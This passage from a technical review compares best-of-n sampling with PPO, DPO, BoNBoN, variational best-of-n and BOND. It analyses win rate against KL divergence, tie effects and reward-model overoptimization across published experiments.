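The last two policies both have a KL divergence of 0.156 nats, and their win rates differ by 1.1 points. Best-of-2 multiplies an answer's probability by twice its quantile score, even when there are ties. The stock answer has a quantile score of one half, so its probability doesn't change. The optimal policy returns the stock answer less often and moves that probability mainly to better answers.

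This gap is only slightly larger than the largest gap without ties, and pass/fail rewards have no gap. But neither Beirami and colleagues nor Gui and colleagues prove a useful bound for every model with repeated answers, and no other published bound appears to exist.

### A conjecture about the best-of-n curve

Beirami and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 7.2) that, for any base model, best-of-n never rises above the curve of win rate against KL divergence that it follows without ties. This ceiling is lower than the tie-free frontier. If this is true, a best-of-n policy with win rate $w$ has a KL divergence of at least $\ell(w)=\log\frac{w}{1-w}+\frac1w-2$.

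No published proof or refutation appears to exist, but a model with four answers is enough to refute it. Let their probabilities, from worst to best, be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and their quantile scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The win rate is

$$0.16(0.2)+0.20(0.5)+0.28(0.7)+0.36(0.9)=0.652,$$

and the KL divergence is

$$0.16\log0.4+0.20\log1+0.28\log1.4+0.36\log1.8=0.1592.$$

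Best-of-2 reaches a 65.2 percent win rate at a KL divergence of 0.1592 nats, which is less than the conjectured minimum of $\ell(0.652) = 0.1616$ nats. At 0.1592 nats, the conjecture would cap the win rate at 65.1 percent. The tie-free frontier there is 66.0 percent, so the ceiling from the splitting argument still holds.

The conjecture fails because, without ties, too much of best-of-n's KL divergence comes from sorting bad answers. In this model, the worst 40 percent of draws are all the same answer, so they can't be sorted. These ties lower both the KL divergence and the win rate of best-of-2, but the KL divergence falls by more than enough to make up for the lost win rate.

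### Plots that use the KL formula

Many papers measure the win rate of best-of-n but take its KL divergence from the formula. The formula gives an upper bound, so any error overstates the KL divergence and makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. For the model with two equally likely answers, the formula gives best-of-4 a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, while the true value is 0.459 nats. This biases comparisons against best-of-n when the KL divergence of a trained model is estimated from samples. The bias is usually negligible when answers are long and varied.

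Using a formula for the win rate as well can have the opposite effect. Best-of-4 would then appear to win 80 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, but no policy for the two-answer model can win more than 74.5 percent of the time at that divergence.

Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate of the KL divergence, which uses the base model's probability $\varepsilon$ of the returned answer. If $s=(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is the chance that n draws never produce that answer, the estimate is

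$$(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}+s\left[\log\big(n(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\big)-1+\frac1n\right].$$

The estimate treats the returned answer as the best possible one and assumes no ties among the rest. It never exceeds the old formula. For best-of-4 with two equally likely answers, it gives 0.499 nats, much closer than the old formula to the true value of 0.459. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the model's best answer, the estimate is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. In practice, the developer knows only the probability of the answer returned. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate is still an upper bound in that case, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

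### Prompts that need different amounts of drift

Without ties, the best possible win rate for a given KL divergence is the same on every prompt, so using the same n everywhere divides the total KL divergence correctly among prompts. Repeated answers and pass/fail rewards create ties, which make the best possible win rate differ between prompts. The best policy still reweights answers by $e^{cu}$ with the same $c$ on every prompt, but the same $c$ can now correspond to a different KL divergence and a different n on each prompt.

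Suppose the reward is pass/fail, and a single draw passes 90 percent of the time on half the prompts and 10 percent on the rest. Best-of-2 raises the win rate from 50 to 54.5 percent on both kinds of prompt, with a KL divergence of 0.071 nats on the easy prompts but only 0.037 on the hard ones. On each prompt, this is the best possible win rate for that KL divergence. But allowing less divergence on the easy prompts and more on the hard ones would raise the average win rate to 55.0 percent at the same average KL divergence, so best-of-2 achieves only about 90 percent of the possible gain.

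A developer could achieve the better division by varying the number of draws. On the easy prompts, best-of-n would take a second draw about 69 percent of the time. On the hard ones, it would always take two draws and add a third about 60 percent of the time. This averages 2.15 draws per prompt, barely more than best-of-2, but the developer has to know which prompts are hard. If best-of-4 is the starting point, the same kind of adjustment adds only about 0.3 percentage points.

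## Measured curves for best-of-n and PPO

The near-optimality theorem puts the best possible win rate only slightly above the best-of-n curve, but only experiments can show how close trained models come to that limit. In the comparisons described here, PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, often much more. The direct comparisons date from 2021 to 2023, and their models are old or small by the standards of 2026. Most of these comparisons optimize one reward and measure quality with another, so they don't test the theorem itself.

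### Human judgements in WebGPT

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They produced the base models by training GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, mostly on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers and optimized against it in two ways: best-of-n (n = 4, 16 or 64) and PPO with a KL penalty.

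At 175 billion parameters, the largest size, people preferred best-of-64 to the base model 68 percent of the time, and they preferred the PPO model to the base model 58 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues stopped PPO at a KL divergence of about 12 nats, summed over everything the model wrote while browsing and answering. The formula gives only 3.17 nats for best-of-64, and best-of-n would need n of about 440,000 to reach 12 nats. PPO therefore achieved the smaller gain with nearly four times the KL divergence, though this comparison covers only one point on each method's curve.

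Both results are far from the frontier. If people always agreed with the reward model, best-of-64 would win 98.5 percent of its comparisons. Its measured win rate is 30 percentage points lower because of errors in the reward model and noise in human judgements. This shortfall is much larger than the theoretical gap between best-of-n and the best possible policy.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for best-of-n's lead. With 64 attempts, it can visit many more websites and choose among the answers with hindsight, while the PPO model has to pick its websites before seeing them. The reward model was trained mainly on answers by the base model and best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO. PPO also needs careful tuning. Tuning the base model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between the base model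 and PPO. Applying best-of-n to the PPO model brought little benefit over best-of-n alone.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Tracing a curve with human judges would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The base model, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, answered a broad range of written instructions.

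Both best-of-n and PPO optimized the proxy reward. As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the base model's average reward set to zero, the following laws fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d).$$

The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Here $\beta$ measures how quickly over-optimization sets in, not the weight on the KL penalty. $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using values of n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The law predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data.

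Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. It returns to the base model's level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For PPO, the gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha'/\beta'-1}$ and returns to the base model's level at $d=e^{\alpha'/\beta'}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. PPO's decline is therefore also more gradual relative to the position of its peak.

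PPO's law cannot be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite. For rewards without heavy tails, Mroueh's bound limits the gain to $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$, which has a finite slope. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but alternatives with a finite slope fitted or extrapolated less well. The same logarithmic form fits win rates for DPO and related methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

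One of their examples shows over-optimization on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer returned by best-of-n | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
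| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appears at n = 10, but further draws replace it with a wrong one that the proxy scores higher. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. The smooth laws describe averages over many prompts, and single questions do not follow them.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the average gold reward falls. Suppose the gold reward is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, and the proxy reward adds independent normal noise with variance $\tau^2$. Any gain in the average proxy reward then raises the average gold reward by a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

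### PPO's larger use of KL divergence

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as $\log n$, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty.

The two methods have similar curves if the horizontal axis shows proxy reward instead of KL divergence. PPO at first has less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but its gold reward later peaks higher. On this evidence, a developer who cared about the highest gold reward and not about drift might choose PPO. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimized a reward.

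Gao and colleagues' main PPO runs had no KL penalty. They maximized the proxy reward alone, so nothing in the objective directly rewarded staying near the frontier. In a separate experiment that varied the strength of the penalty, adding one increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on PPO's settings, most of which they left at the defaults.

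How researchers trace a PPO curve can also affect its height. One method records reward and KL divergence at intervals during a single run. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a partly trained policy may have a lower reward than longer training could achieve at the same KL divergence. They instead trained a separate model for each strength of the KL penalty and let each run roughly converge. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on KL divergence, whatever the penalty, which suggests that this problem was small for their gold curve. However, the proxy reward was higher with a penalty, which suggests that the problem was not small for their proxy curve.

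Eisenstein and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n on two summarization tasks and on dialogue, using n up to 64 for summaries of Reddit posts and up to 32 for dialogue. Their results show why the choice of judge matters. Reward models that differed only in their random seeds had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. During PPO training on the Reddit task, agreement between reward models fell, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. A judge trained on the same preference data as a reward model may share its errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues used both a larger reward model trained on the same data and a separate language model that had not seen that data.

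### A reward without errors

One experiment in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) avoided inaccurate rewards by using the logarithm of the reply's length in tokens, which can be counted exactly. The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and it replied to conversations from Reddit. The plot showed average length against KL divergence. The PPO curve came from several training runs with different penalties and learning rates.

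Best-of-n still produced longer replies than PPO at the same KL divergence, so PPO can fall behind even without errors in the reward model. However, training lasted only half a pass through the data, and the result may not hold for longer or better-tuned runs.

A second experiment used a learned reward for helpful and harmless dialogue, which matched 71 percent of human preferences on test data. It used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to measure win rates against the base model. Best-of-n did best, followed by a blockwise method that picks the best of several continuations every few tokens. PPO was far behind both. In the length experiment, blockwise selection from 6 continuations had roughly the same average length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Blockwise selection can therefore avoid much of best-of-n's computation in at least some tasks.

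*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* uses the formula to calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n in both experiments. Under the length reward, the formula overstates the KL divergence because replies of equal length tie, so the true lead of best-of-n was larger there than the plot showed.

### Curves from 2025 and 2026

More recent work adds curves for PPO and best-of-n, but in separate studies. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with KLQ, a new reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in a dialogue, using a range of KL penalties. They then measured each model's reward and KL divergence on held-out prompts.

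The PPO and KLQ curves were very similar, and both had dips. The true frontier of average reward cannot fall as the KL divergence increases, so a dip means that some runs fell below it or that the measurements were noisy. Brown and colleagues attributed most of the variation to noise. They did few repeat runs, each of which took about five hours on four GPUs.

As a judge, GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's answers to PPO's at every penalty strength on both tasks. With only 32 prompts per task, the margins of error were wide. If the preference is real, two training methods can reach almost the same reward at the same KL divergence and still produce answers of different quality.

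Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They compared best-of-n, for n up to 8,192, with exponential tilting by the proxy reward. Tilting gives the policy that PPO with a KL penalty would reach if training worked perfectly. They approximated this tilted policy by reweighting the stored answers instead of training a policy.

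Their fitted law concerns the amount of preference data instead of the shape of the curve. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ cannot raise the average gold reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving $K$ is the familiar square-root bound. The other limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about the rest. Even the best of $2pM$ normal draws is, on average, no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. Beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ nats, further drift therefore has no more information to use.

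To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each one allowed. They then fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ and in several alternatives. For the smallest proxy, the share of the variation that each fit explained was as follows:

| Preference labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
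| Exact | Best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| Exact | Tilting | 99.1% | 98.8% | 79.5% |
| Noisy | Best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% |
| Noisy | Tilting | 94.7% | 94.9% | 76.7% |

These results are strong evidence against growth as fast as $\sqrt M$, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better for the larger proxies with exact labels. Either way, more data brings diminishing returns. For example, increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

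Best-of-n and tilting follow the same kind of law, but this does not show that they have equal gold reward at each KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues also calculate the two KL divergences differently. At its strongest, tilting always returns the highest-scoring of the 8,192 stored answers, as best-of-8,192 does. Yet the calculation for tilting gives $\log 8{,}192$, or 9.01 nats, while the formula for best-of-n gives 8.01. The formula's result is almost exactly one nat lower because it allows for a fresh set of answers on each run, whereas the calculation for tilting treats the stored answers as the only possible ones. This difference doesn't affect the law for $M$, which uses only the height of the peak, but it would affect a plot of reward against KL divergence.

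Aouad and colleagues also report the skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of the gold rewards for four prompts. This helps to show how much average reward best-of-n might lose with a perfect reward model. The skewness ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, so the longer tail was on the side of bad answers. For normally distributed rewards, which have a skewness of 0, best-of-n achieves 91 to 93 percent of the possible gain in average reward for moderate n. Best-of-n is exactly optimal if rewards fall short of a ceiling by an exponentially distributed amount, which gives them a skewness of −2. The four prompts lie between these two cases, which suggests a fairly small loss, but four prompts are weak evidence and skewness alone does not determine the loss.

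Neither of these newer studies shows best-of-n and a trained policy on the same plot. They also don't test newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another and needs no learned value function. The older PPO results may not carry over to such methods.

### Why PPO can fall below the best-of-n curve

The theorem limits how far a policy can rise above the best-of-n curve but not how far it can fall below it, so it doesn't imply that PPO will do worse than best-of-n. For example, a policy that returned only the worse half of the base model's answers would have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a win rate of 25 percent. Perfect training on the quantile score would give a policy slightly above the best-of-n curve. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* cites Yang and colleagues' theory as a reason for best-of-n's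 lead over PPO. But that theory is about how close best-of-n comes to the policy that PPO is meant to reach, so on its own it implies that the two methods should have similar curves.

PPO may have a lower curve because it optimizes average reward rather than win rate. With normally distributed rewards, this lowers the win rate by about two points at the KL divergence of best-of-64. The loss is larger if rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. For example, if the standard deviation is three times as large on half the prompts, the reward-optimal policy wins 74.9 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for best-of-4 at the same average KL divergence.

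This difference in aims cannot explain why PPO's curve would be below best-of-n's on a plot of the same average reward that PPO maximizes, because the ideal PPO policy is at least as high as best-of-n there. The length experiment is close to this case, but PPO maximized the logarithm of length while the plot showed length itself. That mismatch does not necessarily favour best-of-n. If the logarithm of length were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy would multiply the average length by 6.8 at the KL divergence of best-of-16, compared with 4.2 for best-of-16 itself. The difference in aims is also too small to explain the WebGPT result if the rewards there were roughly normal, because a perfectly trained policy at 12 nats would win over 99.9 percent of comparisons according to the reward model.

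The different ways of calculating KL divergence also cannot explain the lower PPO curves in the older studies, because the formula for best-of-n can only overstate its KL divergence. Researchers estimate a trained policy's KL divergence by averaging the log ratio over answers sampled from that policy, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

Imperfect training is a more likely cause. PPO uses a limited number of samples to estimate which choices were good, and it changes weights that affect the model's answers to every prompt. It can stop before reaching its target or settle on a worse policy. Gao and colleagues obtained extra proxy reward by adding a KL penalty, which shows that their unpenalized runs were below the proxy-reward frontier. Poor training is also the simplest explanation in the length experiment, where the reward was exact.

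A trained policy can also use KL divergence on changes that do nothing for the reward, as Gao and colleagues point out. To separate this wasted drift from the rest, divide the base model's answers into narrow bands $B_1,B_2,\dots$ of similar reward. The KL divergence is then the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_k\pi(B_k)\log\frac{\pi(B_k)}{\pi_0(B_k)}+\sum_k\pi(B_k)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,B_k)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,B_k)\big).$$

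The first part comes from moving probability between bands, which changes the reward. The second comes from raising the probability of some answers relative to others with almost the same reward. Best-of-n has almost none of the second part because it multiplies the probabilities of all answers in a narrow band by nearly the same factor.

For a trained policy, the second part can be large. Suppose the base model begins 1 percent of its answers with a certain phrase, regardless of their quality, and PPO training makes the model use it every time. This adds $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence without changing the win rate. Best-of-256 has a total KL divergence of 4.5 nats and wins 99.6 percent of the time. Small changes can also add up, since an unnecessary 0.02 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 200 tokens.

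The experiments do not separate wasted drift from other failures of training. In a run with a KL penalty, wasted drift is a sign of imperfect training, because the ideal policy has none. In a run without one, it may reflect an objective that does not penalize drift. Researchers could measure wasted drift directly by ranking a PPO model's answers among a large sample from the base model, using the resulting quantile scores to estimate how much of the KL divergence comes from the change in those scores, and subtracting that amount from the total. Training PPO on the quantile score instead of the raw reward would show how much of any shortfall in win rate comes from optimizing raw reward.

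## Measured curves for best-of-n and direct preference optimization

In the experiments that plot both methods, best-of-n has a higher win rate than DPO at the same KL divergence. Several research groups have therefore trained models to imitate best-of-n while generating only one answer per prompt. Some of these models come closer to the best-of-n curve than DPO does. The evidence is from 2023 and 2024 and from models of at most 7 billion parameters. In several tests, the judge was the same reward model that the methods had optimized.

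### What DPO's loss leaves open

DPO would reach the same tilted policy that PPO is meant to reach if the Bradley–Terry model held and the training data compared every possible answer, but a real dataset has only a few pairs per prompt. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the two answers in a pair, so it doesn't change if both answers become less likely by the same factor. The lost probability then goes to other answers that the data may not cover.

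*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with three possible answers. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares either with the third. If the base model gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first two are equally likely. The base model itself therefore has the minimum loss. So does a policy that returns each of the first two half the time, with a KL divergence of 0.41 nats from the base model, and one that returns the third 98 percent of the time and the other two 1 percent each, with a KL divergence of 0.99 nats.

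When annotators always agree on a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, so $\beta$ sets no limit on the drift. IPO (identity preference optimization) addresses this with a squared loss. Write $\Delta$ for the log ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. IPO minimizes

$$\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

which is lowest at a finite gap. But this loss also depends only on the difference, so both answers can still become less likely. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports exactly that for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third method with a hinge loss. Some sequences absent from the data became much more likely.

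A fall in the probability of preferred answers can be harmless. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on the preferred answers before running DPO, so those answers resemble draws from $\pi_0$. The average log ratio over such draws is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which is negative whenever $\pi$ differs from $\pi_0$. In the same paper's experiments on real text, win rates first rose as this average fell, and dropped only later.

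### The first DPO comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues left best-of-n out of their plot of reward against KL divergence for film reviews, but they compared it with DPO on two other tasks, using GPT-4 to judge each method's answers against answers in the dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's win rate at its best setting was 61 percent, higher than PPO's 57 percent and the best result for best-of-n. In dialogue, DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better, and drawing more than 128 answers did not improve best-of-n further.

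GPT-4 was a reasonable judge, since in a check on summaries it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. But the comparison doesn't show how close either method came to the frontier, because it didn't use the base model as the opponent or include KL divergence. Best-of-n also selected answers with a learned reward model, whose errors lowered best-of-n's score with GPT-4.

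Sampling temperature further complicates the comparison. DPO's 61 percent win rate was measured at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so it gives one fixed answer per prompt. The KL divergence of that policy from the base model is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model. If that probability is $e^{-30}$, the divergence is 30 nats, even if training barely changed the network.

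*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plotted win rate against KL divergence for Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 again compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty reached their highest win rates a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model reached the highest KL divergence and had the lowest win rates, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization when trained with IPO.

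DPO therefore over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether its over-optimization is more like PPO's or best-of-n's, because a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fits the win rates about as well as the logarithmic law they used for PPO. Developers can't rely on training statistics to find the peak either, because for DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no correlation with its win rate.

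### Training on the best and worst of eight answers

Gui and colleagues plotted DPO, IPO and best-of-n together. They used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on preferred answers, and tested it on dialogue from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and on Reddit summaries. They treated a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the true reward, using it to rank the sampled answers, relabel the human preference pairs and evaluate the final models. The experiment therefore has no reward errors by construction, as the near-optimality theorem assumes.

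"BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling" tests DPO and IPO at several penalty strengths on two datasets. One is the original set of pairs, whose answers came from a different model, and the other pairs the best and worst of eight answers from the base model. The paper also tests supervised fine-tuning on the best of eight answers and a new method, BoNBoN, with n ranging from 2 to 8.

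BoNBoN came closest to the best-of-n curve on both tasks. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates only by drifting much further from the original model, and their answers became nearly twice as long. Both methods did better when trained on the best-and-worst pairs than on the original pairs, so some of BoNBoN's advantage comes from its data. But BoNBoN also beat DPO and IPO trained on the same kind of pairs, at every penalty tested.

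In dialogue, BoNBoN with n = 8 won about 85 percent of its comparisons with the base model. The formula gives best-of-8 a win rate of 88.9 percent, so BoNBoN imitated it well but not fully. Best-of-n reaches a win rate of 85 percent at a KL divergence of only 0.91 nats. BoNBoN's KL divergence is higher, but it is hard to say precisely by how much because Gui and colleagues plot their estimates without tabulating them.

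### BoNBoN's loss

BoNBoN combines two losses. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the best answer, which raises its likelihood. The second is a squared loss like IPO's, with a gap calculated from the best-of-n distribution. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$, so for the best and worst of n draws the log ratios differ by

$$(n-1)\log\frac{u_{\max}}{u_{\min}}.$$

Gui and colleagues prove that the average of this quantity is

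$$t_n=(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k.$$

The target $t_n$ equals 1 for n = 2 and 18.15 for n = 8. The second loss is $(\Delta-t_n)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in the model being trained. The full loss gives weight 0.005 to the first loss and 0.995 to the second, which makes their contributions roughly equal.

Fine-tuning on the best answers alone improved only marginally on the base model. With the squared loss alone, the model lowered the probability of both answers and tended to write very long ones. Adding the likelihood term prevented this. BoNBoN also needs little tuning, because n determines the gap. When Gui and colleagues made the corresponding $\beta$ five times larger or smaller, either the win rate fell substantially or the answer length changed more.

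Best-of-n minimizes the likelihood term of the loss but not the squared term, although they state that it minimizes both. Under best-of-n, the gap averages $t_n$ but varies from pair to pair, and the squared loss penalizes that variation. For n = 2, the gap is exponentially distributed with mean and variance 1, so best-of-2 has a squared loss of 1. Halving all the log ratios, which gives the fractional best-of-1.5, reduces this loss to 0.5.

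The discrepancy is much larger for n = 8, where best-of-8 has a squared loss of 74. A policy that makes every answer above the median $e^{18.15}$ times as likely, relative to the base model, as every answer below it has a loss of only 2.6. Its loss is low because the best and worst of eight draws fall on opposite sides of the median 127 times out of 128, and the gap is then exactly right. Yet this policy wins 75 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, where best-of-n would win 81 percent.

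The likelihood term favours best-of-8 over this threshold policy, but only by 0.58 nats, or 0.003 after weighting, so perfect optimization of BoNBoN's loss would not produce best-of-8. The measured win rate of about 85 percent suggests that the trained network had not moved close to the threshold policy. BoNBoN's success in these tests is therefore evidence about how the network learns from the loss rather than about the loss's exact minimum.

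### Variational best-of-n

A more direct approach is to minimize the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best-of-n policy, $\pi^{(n)}$. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, did this with PPO. Without ties, substituting the best-of-n density gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{(n)})=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log u]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

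Since $\log n$ is a constant, this is the usual KL-regularized objective with $\log u$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Any algorithm that maximizes a reward with a KL penalty can therefore imitate best-of-n. Raising n only weakens the penalty, so it doesn't require more draws during training.

The method estimates $u$ by comparing each answer's reward with the rewards of stored draws from the base model. Amini and colleagues found that estimates from 250 draws were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600 on all 5,000 prompts they checked. Results were still competitive with 32 draws per prompt, which took ten minutes on one GPU. However, their statistical test measures the largest error anywhere in the distribution and is a weak check on the very top. Two hundred draws cannot reliably separate an answer at the 99.5th percentile from the best one, although best-of-512 raises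 the best answer's probability 13 times as much as the other's.

Their first experiment trained a small GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward and also judged the results. They made 32 or 33 training runs per method and counted which runs lay on the Pareto front, meaning that no other trained model did better on one axis without doing worse on the other. The runs on the front divided as follows:

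| Method | Share of the front for win rate | Share of the front for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n was above all four methods, but Amini and colleagues calculated its win rate and KL divergence here from the formulas rather than measuring them. The shares also count runs and ignore distances, so a method could make up half the front while beating the others only slightly. By these shares, PPO still did much better on average reward, the quantity it maximizes, than on win rate.

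BoNBoN performed poorly in this experiment, in contrast to Gui and colleagues' findings, possibly because n went as high as 512. At n = 512, the squared loss targets an average gap of about 3,480 nats between the best and worst answers, compared with 18 at n = 8. A network may not be able to learn anything useful from such a large target.

The second experiment, on Reddit summaries, used a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, a reward model of the same size for training, and a separate reward model with 6.9 billion parameters as the judge. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate against the base model at every sampling temperature from 0.25 to 1. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and was about equal to it at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the two lower temperatures.

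The separate judge makes this better evidence of real improvement, but the two reward models are from the same family and score the same task, so they may share errors. The main results also don't include KL divergence. Amini and colleagues set PPO's $\beta$ to 0.05 as the equivalent of n = 100, but a penalty on raw reward has no fixed equivalent on the scale of $\log u$, so PPO and variational best-of-n may have moved away from the reference model by quite different amounts.

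### BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set the same target but measured the distance to it differently. Their loss is a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\|\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^{(n)}).$$

The first term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, and the second is the variational objective. In a test on news summaries with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two reduced both divergences. Fine-tuning alone did worse on the average of $\log u$. Gui and colleagues and Amini and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on best-of-n answers was a poor way to imitate best-of-n sampling.

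BOND can reach a large n in small steps. The better of two best-of-m answers is a best-of-2m answer, so a model that has learned best-of-2 can serve as the starting point for learning best-of-4, then best-of-8 and so on. The result is exact only if the model learns each step perfectly. On the news summaries, training in steps gave essentially the same trade-off between the average of $\log u$ and KL divergence as training on a fixed n.

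The practical version, J-BOND, updates the starting point gradually and uses only two draws from it per prompt. Two draws are too few to estimate $\log u$, so J-BOND gives an answer a reward of $-\log16$ if it scores below both draws and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore $-(1-u)^2\log16$, which equals $\log u$ for a median answer. For the first step from the base model, tilting by this average reward would in principle give a win rate of 67.6 percent at 0.209 nats, about 0.6 percentage points below the frontier. Best-of-2 is about 0.9 points below the frontier.

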